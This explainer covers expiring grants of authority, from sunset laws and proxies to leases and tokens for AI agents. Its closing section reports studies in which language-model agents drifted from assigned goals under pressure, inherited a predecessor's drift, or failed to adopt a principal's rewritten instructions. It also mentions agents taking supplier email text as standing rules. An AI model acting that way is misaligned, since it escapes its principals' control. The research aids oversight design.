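# Grants of authority that expire unless renewed: how to design them and judge them

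## What a self-expiring grant of authority is

A self-expiring grant of authority is permission to act on someone else's behalf that ends automatically, on a set date or when a stated event occurs, unless someone with the right to renew it does so. Legislatures write such grants into statutes, companies elect directors for one-year terms, and software engineers issue access credentials that expire after an hour. Writers on computer security have proposed the same arrangement for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email, a browser or a payment card.

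The *principal* is the person or body that gives authority, and the *agent* uses it on the principal's behalf. The agent can be an official, an agency, a program or an AI system. A *grant* is the principal's act of letting the agent do specified things, within a scope and for a *term*, the period for which the grant is valid. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that such an act hands over authority and responsibility along with the task.

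Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts for another and under the other's control. A program is not a person, so it is not an agent in that sense. The legal rules are still useful here because lawyers have had to work out when one person's permission to act for another ends.

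Most software permissions have no expiry date. An administrator assigns a role, and its permissions stay in force until somebody changes them. The blog post *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* calls this standing authority and contrasts it with delegated authority, which a principal gives for a specific purpose, under defined conditions and for a limited period.

Suppose a wholesaler installs an AI purchasing agent that may order up to $5,000 of stock a week from approved suppliers, using the firm's card and email. This is standing authority, because it has a scope but no end date. To make it expire, the firm has to decide several more things. The entries below, including the ninety days, are illustrations.

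| Part of the grant | What it settles | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the agent may do, and with what | Order stock from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 a week, with the firm's card and email |
| Term | How long the grant is valid | Ninety days |
| Ending events | What ends the grant before the term is over | The firm stops selling the goods in question |
| Renewal | Who may give a further term, and on what showing | The purchasing manager, after reading the order log and the disputed invoices |
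| Consequences of lapse | What stops, and who takes over unfinished work | Ordering stops; a named employee handles deliveries still on their way |

*Renewal* is a decision to extend the grant for another term. The "showing" is the evidence that the person renewing the grant must have. If no showing is required, the manager can keep the agent running for years by clicking a button every ninety days. This is *rubber-stamp renewal*, which means renewing a grant without examining whether it is still justified.

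### Lapse, revocation, suspension and review

A grant *lapses* when its term runs out or a stated condition comes true, without anyone acting to end it. The principal *revokes* a grant by ending it early. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and the principal can generally revoke even after agreeing to a fixed period. The main exceptions are powers held as security, such as for a debt, and certain irrevocable proxies. Under the *Model Business Corporation Act* (2016), a template for American state company law, shareholders may likewise remove a director with or without cause unless the company's articles require cause.

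A principal who relies on revocation alone has to notice that something is wrong, remember that the grant exists, and shut it off. The last step can be more work than it sounds, because if the wholesaler only tells its agent to stop buying, the card still works. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop automated actions already under way.

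*Suspension* stops the agent from using its authority without ending the grant. The wholesaler might freeze the card while it looks into an odd invoice, then unfreeze it a week later. The agent then resumes work under the old grant without anyone having to justify it again. A well-drafted grant states whether the term keeps running during a freeze, because if it doesn't, the agent can return to service long after everyone expected its authority to end.

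Self-expiring grants are easy to confuse with periodic reviews, since both put a date in the calendar. If the reviewer is ill, busy or has left, a permission with a ninety-day term ends, while one subject only to a quarterly access review continues. An August 2026 op-ed, Cyber Daily's *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, describes expiry as a reversal of the burden, because a person has to decide whether access continues.

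### Three models

A *sunset clause* ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature extends it. Gersen (2007) pointed out in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law and a permanent one can have the same content. For example, a permanent statute that raises military spending by 10 percent a year produces the same budgets as a series of one-year statutes that each raise it by 10 percent. The two kinds of law "differ only in their respective default rules", meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing. Gersen thought this difference very large in practice because passing any legislation takes so much effort. Congress let the ten-year federal ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law that followed the attacks of September 11.

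A fixed-term appointment gives a person an office for a set period, after which somebody must reappoint or replace them. Under the Delaware Code's provisions on *Meetings of stockholders*, for example, stockholders normally elect company directors at an annual meeting. If the company misses the date by 30 days, or has set no date and lets 13 months go by, any stockholder or director may ask a court to order the meeting. Meanwhile the company's acts remain valid. Offices often have a *holdover*, a rule that lets the office-holder stay after the term ends until a successor takes over. A permission can likewise continue until someone decides whether to renew it. Somebody then needs the power to force a decision, or the fixed term may never end.

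A *capability token* is a digital credential that lets its holder do specified things, usually until an expiry time written into it. The service that receives the token checks the time and refuses late requests, so nobody has to remember to end the authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out a framework for authorising AI agents, classes this as conditional delegation, with time as the condition; a token may carry a "not before" time as well as an expiry. Designers commonly add *attenuation*, the rule that authority passed on cannot be wider or last longer than the authority received. If the purchasing agent hands price comparison to a second agent, the second agent's token must not outlast the purchasing agent's. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the CAPMAS system, which combines attenuating tokens with a method for selecting the scope a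 task needs.

An unexpired token does not prove that the principal still wants the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid credential is not enough for any call an agent makes to an outside tool, because it does not establish that the right principal has authorised that specific action in the current context.

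### Authority that ends without a date

At common law, an agent's authority can end once its purpose has gone, even if no expiry date has passed and nobody has revoked it. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, actual authority ends as the agent and principal agreed, or when circumstances arise from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". This follows from section 2.01, which defines actual authority by the agent's reasonable belief, at the moment of acting, that the principal wants the act done. For example, a buyer told to stock up for a summer fair has to stop on hearing that the organisers have cancelled it.

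The rule is a rather weak safeguard. It relies on the agent to notice the change and to reach a conclusion that ends the agent's own job. Facts that the agent could not reasonably have known do not count, however much they would have mattered to the principal. If the two sides disagree, a court decides after the stock has already reached the warehouse.

Company law also supplies a default expiry date when a shareholder who cannot attend a meeting appoints a proxy to vote the shares. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, the appointment lasts for the term given in the form, or 11 months if the form gives none. According to the drafters' comment, the 11-month limit means that the company will normally have to ask for a new appointment at least once every 12 months. In Delaware, nobody may vote under a proxy more than three years after its date unless the proxy provides for a longer period.

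Both figures are defaults, which a shareholder can change by writing a different term into the form. A hard cap is a limit that the form can't extend. California uses both, according to the National Law Review (2024). An ordinary company's proxy expires there after 11 months unless the form provides otherwise, while a nonprofit's proxy can never run beyond three years. The wording of a default can also affect which terms a shareholder may choose. The North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 55-7-22* lets the form set a "different" period, but the Vermont Statutes' section on *Proxies* mentions only a "longer" one, which on its face doesn't provide for a shareholder who wants six months.

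An event can set the term instead of a fixed period. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Guidance on Drafting Proxies* (2023) reports a bankruptcy court's view that an event, such as the satisfaction of a judgment, can fix a proxy's duration. It is also possible for only part of a grant to expire. In the text that the New York State Senate publishes, certain irrevocable proxies become revocable after three years, or sooner if the form gives a shorter period, unless the period of irrevocability is renewed. The proxy continues but loses its protection against revocation. Drafters sometimes remove expiry altogether. The Model Act once set a ten-year limit on voting trusts, in which shareholders transfer their shares to a trustee who votes them, but it now leaves any limit to the parties.

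### Why outsiders may rely on authority that has ended

An agent may still be able to bind the principal to third parties after the grant has ended. *Apparent authority* is the power to bind a principal that arises when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends instead on the agent's own reasonable belief. The agent and a supplier may learn of the same event weeks apart, so the two kinds of authority can end weeks apart. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent has authority.

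Suppose the purchasing agent's grant lapses on a Friday, and on Monday a fault lets it email its usual order to a supplier that has already filled forty like it. The supplier sees the same address and wording, and ships the goods. The wholesaler may well have to pay. The case is harder to classify legally because a program sent the order, but the supplier still believed the order was authorized because the wholesaler had given the program an email account.

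The rule makes practical sense because the principal can warn the supplier with one message, whereas the supplier cannot look into the principal's files. According to Chest of Books' older commercial-law text *By Terms Of Original Agreement*, revoking a general agency is usually ineffective against third persons until they have notice. Under a similar rule in the Model Act, a company may count a proxy's vote after the shareholder has died if the officer who tabulates the votes has not yet received notice of the death, because a company with scattered shareholders has no other feasible way to find out.

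An expiry date kept only in the wholesaler's own records therefore only partly protects it. The card issuer can refuse a late payment, but an email carries no expiry time, and an order sent by email may commit the firm before anyone charges the card. If the firm tells suppliers at the outset that the agent's authority ends on 31 March unless the firm confirms otherwise, a supplier who ships on an order placed on 1 April has a much weaker argument that the order binds the firm.

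### How the purchasing agent's grant goes stale

*Stale authority* is authority that an agent can still use but that the principal would no longer give if they knew the current facts. This can happen to the wholesaler even if no one changes the grant.

Suppose an approved supplier changes hands, and the new owner starts shipping inferior goods under the old name. A human buyer might hear about it and ask the manager what to do, but the program still orders from the supplier because its name is on the approved list.

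The software can also change. The vendor may replace the language model, or the agent may save a line from a supplier's email as a lasting instruction to itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how a later version inherits the permission a user gave after evaluating an earlier one. The $5,000 limit still caps weekly spending, but the firm never decided to trust the new version with the money. The common-law rule helps little, because it depends on the judgment of the agent that has changed.

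In the third possibility, the purchasing manager who read the order log takes another job, and the successor does not know that the agent exists. The agent and its suppliers have not changed. The manager's departure does not in itself end the agent's authority, because the principal is the firm rather than the manager. Yet the firm would be unlikely to give its card today to a program that nobody is watching.

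The agent's behaviour can produce the same result through *mandate drift*, the growing gap between what the principal authorised and what the agent does under the grant. An agent that began by reordering packing tape might start accepting year-long supply contracts at $400 a week. Each payment is far below the limit, but each contract commits the firm to $20,800. Zhang and Zhang argue that a new phase of a task can require different authority even when the model and its tools stay the same. Their example is a coding agent that goes from testing software to releasing it.

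### The authority lease

The Cyber Daily op-ed proposes an "authority lease" for every AI agent in production (in real use rather than on trial). The lease would name an accountable human owner and a narrow purpose, list the systems, data and actions open to the agent, set "a fixed expiration or review date", and state the evidence required for renewal. The op-ed gives no results from firms that have tried this. It also omits two parts of a complete grant: the events that should end it early and how to handle unfinished work after it lapses. The words "or review" weaken the proposal too, because a permission with a review date but no expiry continues if the review is missed.

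Zhang and Zhang give the same phrase a formal meaning. Their lease consists of a goal *g*, a phase *p*, a set of resources *R*, a set of permitted effect types *E* and a budget τ, all within a context *C* that the grant fixes at the start:

L = ⟨C; g, p, R, E, τ⟩

For the purchasing agent, *g* is keeping the warehouse stocked, *p* is reordering, *R* includes the card and the email account, and *E* covers sending orders and paying for them. A lease passed to a helper may not exceed the original in any of these fields, a rule called attenuation. The lease is "fresh" as long as nobody has revoked or suspended it and the agent has taken fewer than τ protected actions, which are actions that require an outside monitor's permission.

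The budget τ counts actions rather than days. A purchasing agent with a budget of forty orders might use it up in one busy month, while an agent the firm stopped using and forgot about would hold an unused lease indefinitely. Zhang and Zhang note that a deployment can have a deadline as well as a budget, and only the deadline would end the forgotten agent's authority.

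## Whether a grant should lapse by default

The argument for letting grants lapse by default has four premises:

1. Principals often fail to revoke authority that they no longer want an agent to have.
2. Grants become less suitable as time passes.
3. Continuing a grant by mistake costs more than losing one by mistake.
4. Having to decide again makes the principal look at new information.

If all four premises are true of a grant, the principal should give it an expiry date. But each premise is false of some grants, and much of the debate about temporary law since the 1780s has been about how often the premises are false.

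### Why not just revoke it?

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, proposed in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that every law should expire after nineteen years. He started from the claim that the earth belongs to the living, who may use what they inherit but cannot bind the people who come after them. He chose nineteen years because, according to mortality tables, half the adults alive at any moment would die in roughly that time. Enforcing a law for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right".

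Jefferson expected the reply that a new generation can repeal the laws it dislikes. He answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent", because the people cannot assemble to vote and their representatives do not represent them equally. He added that factions and bribery corrupt the legislature, and that every proposal has to get past various checks. In practice, he thought, a law of limited duration was "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

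The point about repeal holds even if one rejects the theory about generations. It applies to any principal who finds it harder to end a grant than to leave it alone. Gersen reports that Elbridge Gerry used it in the First Congress to defend an expiry date for a customs law, arguing that without one the president or a single house could block repeal. In a company, the obstacle may only be that the manager who knew about the agent has left.

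Legislatures do sometimes repeal laws. Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three years, although it would have expired after five. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, calls laws without an expiry date "lasting" rather than permanent because legislatures can repeal them. Kysar's example is the ban on travel to the United States by HIV-positive foreigners, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and lifted in 2008, after scientists came to agree that such travel posed little health risk. But the ban lasted fifteen years, so the example supports Jefferson about as well as it supports Kysar.

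The premise is weakest where the principal sees the agent's work every day and can stop it in one step. A manager whose AI assistant sorts incoming email into folders will soon notice if invoices go missing, and can switch the assistant off.

### Grants that age slowly

Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina told the First Congress that a perpetual law could be justified only by circumstances that would make it equally necessary "now, and on all future occasions". Some grants come close to meeting that test. A program authorized to close a factory's gas valve when a sensor detects a leak will be as useful in ten years as it is today, provided that somebody maintains the sensor. An AI purchasing agent is different because its vendor can replace the underlying model at any time. The speed at which the relevant facts change is a better guide than age to whether a grant is out of date.

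### The cost of a mistaken lapse

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature may not take back, and ordinary laws.

A constitution that expired unless the people renewed it could leave the country with no government if they acted too late. Frequent revision would also create factions and deprive the constitution of the respect that comes with age. Public debts belong among the irrevocable promises, and they can benefit people not yet born. Madison gave the example of debts taken on to repel a conquest, and doubted that nineteen years would always be enough to repay them.

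He objected to expiry dates on ordinary laws for practical reasons. Most property rights depend on such laws. If the legislature did not renew them in time, the rights would disappear, and the people who wanted to restore them would fight those who wanted something new. Even the possibility of this would lower property values as the expiry date approached. It would also discourage steady work and give shrewd people an advantage over the rest.

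Jefferson had said that the obstacles to passing laws make repeal unreliable. Madison pointed out that the same obstacles make renewal unreliable, so a legislature can lose a good law because it fails to renew it. Principals therefore have to ask whether keeping a bad grant or losing a good one would do more harm, and the answer varies from grant to grant.

Madison also defended letting laws stand by default as a matter of principle. He argued that if people leave a law in place, we may infer that they agree to it. Without such tacit assent, he thought, even majority rule would have no foundation, because everyone who came of age would have to accept it expressly. This argument is weaker for a forgotten software permission. Citizens know that property law exists and can object to it, but a new purchasing manager who has never heard of the firm's AI agent has not agreed to anything by staying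 silent.

Madison supported expiry for some laws. He told Jefferson he would like the principle kept in view as a "salutary curb" on burdening later generations. At the Constitutional Convention he had predicted that legislatures would limit the duration of doubtful laws, so that those laws would need renewal instead of repeal. In the First Congress he successfully proposed the expiry date for the customs law. His position is consistent if judged by the harm a lapse would do. Congress can pass a lapsed tax again after losing some revenue, but a gap in property law might leave owners unable to defend what they have.

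An expiry date can do harm even if the grant never lapses. Kysar argues that Social Security, the federal pension system that Congress created in the 1930s, would have failed as a pension if it had had a ten-year sunset, because workers could not have relied on it when planning their retirement. Businesses have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In its 2007 annual report, General Electric warned investors that a valuable tax provision might expire, although Congress had extended it all four previous times.

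So the third premise fails for grants that other people build long-term plans on. It also fails for protective grants such as the gas shut-off, where a one-night gap could be disastrous.

### What a forced decision adds

The United States Constitution forbids Congress to appropriate money for the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in Federalist 26, one of the essays he wrote to win support for the Constitution. As Gersen recounts, Hamilton expected the limit to make legislators consider at least every two years whether to keep an army, and vote on it in front of their constituents. He also expected the opposition party to draw the public's attention to the question each time. Hamilton added that an army large enough to threaten liberty could only grow by stages, which would require "a continued conspiracy for a series of time".

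Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Congress might well repeal a measure clearly against the public interest even without an expiry date. Temporary laws may also be easier to pass, and legislators may examine a renewal less closely than a new law. If so, expiry could produce more bad policy.

Gersen's own case for temporary law is about information, and has three parts.

The simplest benefit of letting a grant lapse by default is that it helps legislators correct errors. At the renewal date they have at least as much information as they had at the start, so deciding in stages is more likely to end in the right policy. The benefit is larger when the original decision was more likely to be wrong. If it was probably right, a second vote adds little information and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

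Gersen also expects expiry to limit the damage from overreaction. People tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. After a terrorist attack, for instance, voters may demand stronger measures than the risk justifies, and legislators may be unable to refuse. A temporary law lets legislators act at once and put off any long-term commitment until the alarm has faded.

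Lobbyists often know more than legislators and have reasons to hide some of it. If lobbyists have to come back for a renewal, legislators can punish them for misleading Congress. Venture capitalists similarly pay a new company in instalments and can stop paying if it disappoints them.

For these reasons Gersen recommends a presumption in favour of temporary law when legislatures respond to newly recognised risks. Kysar replies that people also underreact to new risks. They tolerate dangers they already live with, and they give more weight to the immediate cost of a regulation than to the harm it would prevent later. Legislators spent decades trying to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Where the public underreacts, a sunset may remove a protection that was already too weak.

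Gersen's study of the laws that followed the attacks of September 11 gives the theory only partial support. Insurers told Congress that they could not price terrorism risk, and obtained a temporary federal programme to cover part of the losses. The hearings did not emphasise that insurers had been asking for similar help with natural disasters since the 1980s, though this was surely relevant. The prospect of a renewal debate had apparently not made the insurers more candid, a result that Gersen calls "something of an embarrassment for one portion of the theory". When the programme came up for renewal, Congress did consider a range of options, and then extended it with higher thresholds for federal help and another sunset.

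Kysar adds that an expiry date can distort the evidence collected before it. Taxpayers hurry to use a temporary tax cut, so their response is weak evidence of how they would respond to a lasting one. A company may put off expensive changes if it expects an environmental rule to expire. Trials of AI agents have the same weakness. If the vendor gives the wholesaler extra help during the first ninety days, the order log for those days will make the agent look better than it is.

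A forced decision is therefore worth little when the person renewing the grant has no new evidence, or has no time to read it.

### What it costs to keep deciding

Gersen argues that a temporary law doesn't always take more work than a permanent one, even though the legislature has to pass it repeatedly. *Enactment costs* include the effort of getting a law through committees and both houses. *Maintenance costs* come from later fights over repealing or amending it.

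A temporary law is usually cheaper to enact the first time, since its opponents have less to lose. If maintenance costs nothing, the temporary law is cheaper overall when

E_T + δ^k·E_R < E_P

Here E_T is the cost of enacting the temporary law, E_R the cost of re-enacting it after *k* years, and E_P the cost of enacting a permanent one. The discount factor δ is below 1 because legislators care less about future costs than present ones.

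Suppose the permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass, the temporary one takes 70 each time, the term is three years and the yearly discount factor δ is 0.95. Passing the temporary law and renewing it once then takes 70 + 60 = 130 units, with the renewal discounted. The temporary law would take less effort than the permanent one only if δ were below about 0.75.

The effort of defending a law can reverse the result. Few opponents will put much effort into repealing a law that is about to expire anyway, whereas supporters of a permanent law may have to defend it every year. If the temporary law needs no defence during its term and the permanent one takes 10 units a year to defend, the permanent law's total over the three years is about 127, almost the same as the temporary law's 130. At 15 units a year it is about 141, so the temporary law has the lower total, at least up to its first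 renewal. Gersen concludes that neither form always has the higher total. But expiry does predictably shift work to a later legislature, which must re-enact the law if it is to continue.

Kysar objects that some people profit from this repeated work. Interest groups give legislators campaign contributions and other favours in return for laws that benefit them. A legislator's threat to repeal a lasting law is weak because repeal takes so much effort. Letting a law expire takes none, so the beneficiaries of a temporary law have a stronger reason to keep giving. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who described telling clients they would be lucky to get even a six-month extension of their tax break, then getting them a year and being hired again. When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent, after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans wrote to ask for another extension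 instead.

This is good evidence against sunsets that serve mainly to make a tax cut look cheaper in the budget, but weaker evidence against expiry in general. Kysar would relax the presumption against temporary laws for emergencies and experiments, so Kysar and Gersen are fairly close on newly recognised risks, despite their opposite presumptions. The objection about favours also applies outside legislatures. If a software vendor can reward the manager who renews its agent, a ninety-day term gives the vendor four opportunities a year to do so.

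### Whether a sunset wins support for a law people would otherwise oppose

Expiry would be less attractive as a safeguard if it led people to approve grants they would otherwise have refused. A security officer might approve a grant of authority to an AI agent despite having doubts about it, because the grant lasts only ninety days.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in Congress. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress and found that 13 percent of those with sunset provisions became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. Sponsors chose which bills to make temporary, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of bill they chose. Fagan and Bilgel tried to isolate the effect with a statistical model and estimated that adding a sunset to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60 percent.

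In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) ran a randomised experiment on the question with 1,639 American adults recruited online in autumn 2019. Each participant read about one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, neutral or conservative. The liberal overdose law, for example, legalised supervised places to inject drugs, the neutral one trained people who respond to overdoses, and the conservative one raised penalties for possession.

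Underhill and Ayres also varied whether and how the law would expire. Some participants read that the law had no sunset. Others read that the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, or unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Everyone then rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale.

Neither kind of sunset raised support overall. Both kinds made liberals more favourable to conservative laws but did not make conservatives more favourable to liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side compromises. Participants also thought Congress was less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had a sunset.

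The difference between liberals and conservatives is tentative. Underhill and Ayres had predicted that the two groups would respond equally, and they designed the sample to detect effects across all participants rather than within subgroups. They also ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The participants were members of the public rather than legislators, and more of them were liberal than conservative.

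The experiment gives little support to the fear that a sunset makes people accept whatever they would otherwise oppose. It does suggest that a sunset can win some people over, and that they expect a real review later. A principal should therefore consider whether each temporary grant would be acceptable for its whole term, without counting in its favor a review that may never happen.

### Expiry as covert repeal

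An official who controls renewals can also use expiry to get rid of something without openly deciding to. On 9 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, that told ten federal agencies and sub-agencies to attach expiry dates to their energy regulations. Existing rules would expire one year after their agency's sunset rule took effect, unless the agency extended them. An agency could extend a rule as often as it liked, by up to five years at a time, after inviting public comment and finding that an extension was warranted.

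The order's stated purpose was to make agencies re-examine their rules periodically, but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025), promised "the automatic rescission of outdated regulations", with every rule that the agencies did not extend gone by 30 September 2026. The order also let the White House budget director exempt new rules that reduced regulation overall, so the burden of renewal fell mainly on rules that restrained industry.

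An American agency that wants to repeal a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. If the regulation has an expiry date, the agency may get the same result by doing nothing. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), one commenter raised this objection to the Department of Energy's plan to put expiry dates on regulations. The department had promised comment periods, but the regulations would expire even if it never held them.

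So far the order has achieved much less than the fact sheet promised. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) did not appear until May. It would have put a one-year limit on 21 parts of the federal code, including those on greenhouse-gas reporting and the protection of contractors' employees. The department withdrew it on 9 July after adverse comments, but an identical proposal was still pending that month.

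The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) went further, but with less important rules. Its *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) attached sunset dates to 53 regulations. The measure took effect on 5 December 2025, except for one provision that FERC dropped after an objection, and the regulations expire a year later unless FERC extends them. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025), they include ten obsolete filing requirements and seventeen rules tied to gas-pricing provisions that Congress had already repealed. Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations* also mentions a requirement to supply notices on floppy disks.

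One reply to the covert-repeal objection is that whoever controls renewal should have to announce a decision and give reasons, even when the decision is to let something end. Another is to consider what is expiring, because the agent can do less after a grant of authority lapses, but a lapsed restriction lets the people it restrained do more. The wholesaler should put an expiry date on its purchasing agent's use of the card, but not on the $5,000 weekly limit, because if only the limit lapsed, the agent could spend without a weekly limit.

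### Choosing between lapse, revocation and review

A principal can let a grant lapse by default, leave it standing and rely on revocation, or schedule a review without an expiry date. The first four quantities below describe what happens to a grant that has become unwanted, and the rest describe the price of guarding against it:

- *p* is the chance that the grant has become unwanted by the end of the term.
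- *r* is the chance that an unwanted grant would continue if nobody had scheduled a review or an expiry.
- *s* is the chance that somebody would renew an unwanted grant on expiry.
- *C* is the loss from continuing an unwanted grant.
- *q* is the chance that a grant the principal still wants would lapse by mistake.
- *L* is the loss from such a lapse.
- *K* is the cost of making the decision.

Lapse by default is better than a standing grant when

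p(r − s)C > (1 − p)qL + K

The left side is the harm that expiry prevents. The right side is the expected harm from mistaken lapses, plus the cost of deciding. A scheduled review carries no risk of a mistaken lapse, but more unwanted grants survive it, because a grant continues if its review is missed. If *v* is the chance that an unwanted grant survives a scheduled review, lapse is better than review when p(v − s)C > (1 − p)qL.

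The table applies the rule to the purchasing agent, the gas shut-off and the email sorter over ninety days. The figures are invented, and *p* is 10 percent throughout.

| | Purchasing agent | Gas shut-off | Email sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted grant continues with no review or expiry (*r*) | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Unwanted grant survives a scheduled review (*v*) | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| Unwanted grant gets renewed on expiry (*s*) | 20% | 20% | 5% |
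| Loss from continuing it (*C*) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Wanted grant lapses by mistake (*q*) | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Loss from a mistaken lapse (*L*) | $2,000 | $500,000 | $50 |
| Cost of deciding (*K*) | $100 | $100 | $20 |
| Gain from lapse, compared with a standing grant | $610 | −$3,800 | −$21 |
| Gain from review, compared with a standing grant | $400 | $400 | −$19 |
| Best choice | Lapse by default | Scheduled review | Standing grant with revocation |

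The purchasing agent's authority should lapse by default, because a forgotten agent can waste a lot of money, while a mistaken lapse means a few days of ordering by hand. This depends on the manager reviewing renewals carefully. With the other figures unchanged, expiry becomes worse than a standing grant once the manager renews more than about half of the unwanted grants.

The gas shut-off may also become unwanted, for instance if a faulty sensor keeps stopping production. But even a 1 percent chance of losing it by mistake outweighs any benefit of letting it expire. A scheduled review is better, provided someone other than the reviewer can insist on it when it is overdue. For the email sorter, neither expiry nor a scheduled review is worth the trouble, since the manager will notice a problem and switch it off.

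*K* should include what other people spend preparing for a lapse that may never happen. Madison saw this cost in falling property values. When thousands of people rely on a grant, this cost can be far larger than the cost of the decision itself.

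## What makes a grant stale, and which events should end it

A ninety-day term only loosely limits how long stale authority can last. If the purchasing agent's grant becomes unwanted on a random day of its term, the agent can keep ordering for another 45 days on average, which at $5,000 a week is about $32,000 of stock. The firm could shorten the term and renew more often. It could also name in advance the events that end or suspend the grant, so that the agent stops soon after one occurs.

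Four kinds of change can make a grant stale:

- The agent changes, for example because its vendor replaces the model or somebody connects a new tool.
- The task reaches a phase in which mistakes cost more, as when a program that has only drafted orders starts sending them.
- The surroundings change while the agent and its task stay the same.
- The principal wants something different.

An expiry date eventually ends a grant affected by any of these events, but no sooner than if the event had not happened. If the vendor replaces the model on the third day of a 90-day grant, the new model holds the authority for the remaining 87 days.

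### Changes in the agent, the task and the surroundings

Zhang and Zhang divide changes in the agent and its task into six overlapping classes. The purchasing examples are illustrations.

| Class | What changes | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The model, its instructions, its skills or its lasting memory | The vendor replaces the model |
| Capability | The tools, services or credentials within reach | The firm connects the accounting system |
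| Delegation | The helpers that act for the agent | A second agent starts negotiating prices |
| Task or phase | The consequences of the next step | The agent goes from drafting orders to sending them |
| Trust context | Outside text becomes a lasting instruction | The agent saves a line from a supplier's email as a rule |
| Enforcement | The safeguards around the agent | Somebody turns off the alert for large orders |

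A check that only compares software versions cannot detect a change of phase. An unchanged list of tools is weak evidence that the tools themselves are unchanged, because a tool can keep its name while the remote service behind it changes.

The six classes leave out changes in the outside world. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that a firm has tested and approved under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can make those assumptions false without changing the agent. The test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply to the current market. Similarly, a purchasing agent's clean order log from three ordinary months is weak evidence of how it will buy during a shortage, when prices double and unfamiliar sellers appear.

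Shajari proposes reducing the agent's authority until the evidence fits again. The trading agent might get lower position limits, need human approval for each trade, or be allowed only to make recommendations. Orders already queued would need fresh approval under the new limits. Shajari has tested the scheme in one domain, with a simulated broker.

### Do agents keep to what they were told?

A grant can also go stale through mandate drift, even if nobody changes the software. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how far language-model agents stray from their instructions during long tasks.

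Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four now-old models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent then received emails and news articles that argued for the opposite goal, though none ordered it to switch. The drift score was how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks matching its assigned goal than in a run without pressure. An agent that put in 80 percent without pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2.

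Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs. When the instructions just stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal.

A second test is closer to an expiring grant. The agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, notice when that phase ended, and return to cutting emissions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling what they already held than at changing what they bought. A purchasing agent with the same weakness would stop placing new orders of the old kind but leave existing standing orders running.

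Newer models drift less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, of agents ordering an emergency-room queue, most models recovered, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

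Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the principal's wishes change. They let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to tell it to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually adopted it. A principal who edits the instructions therefore cannot assume the old mandate has ended. These results also suggest a renewed agent should start without its predecessor's full history, or at least that somebody should read the history first.

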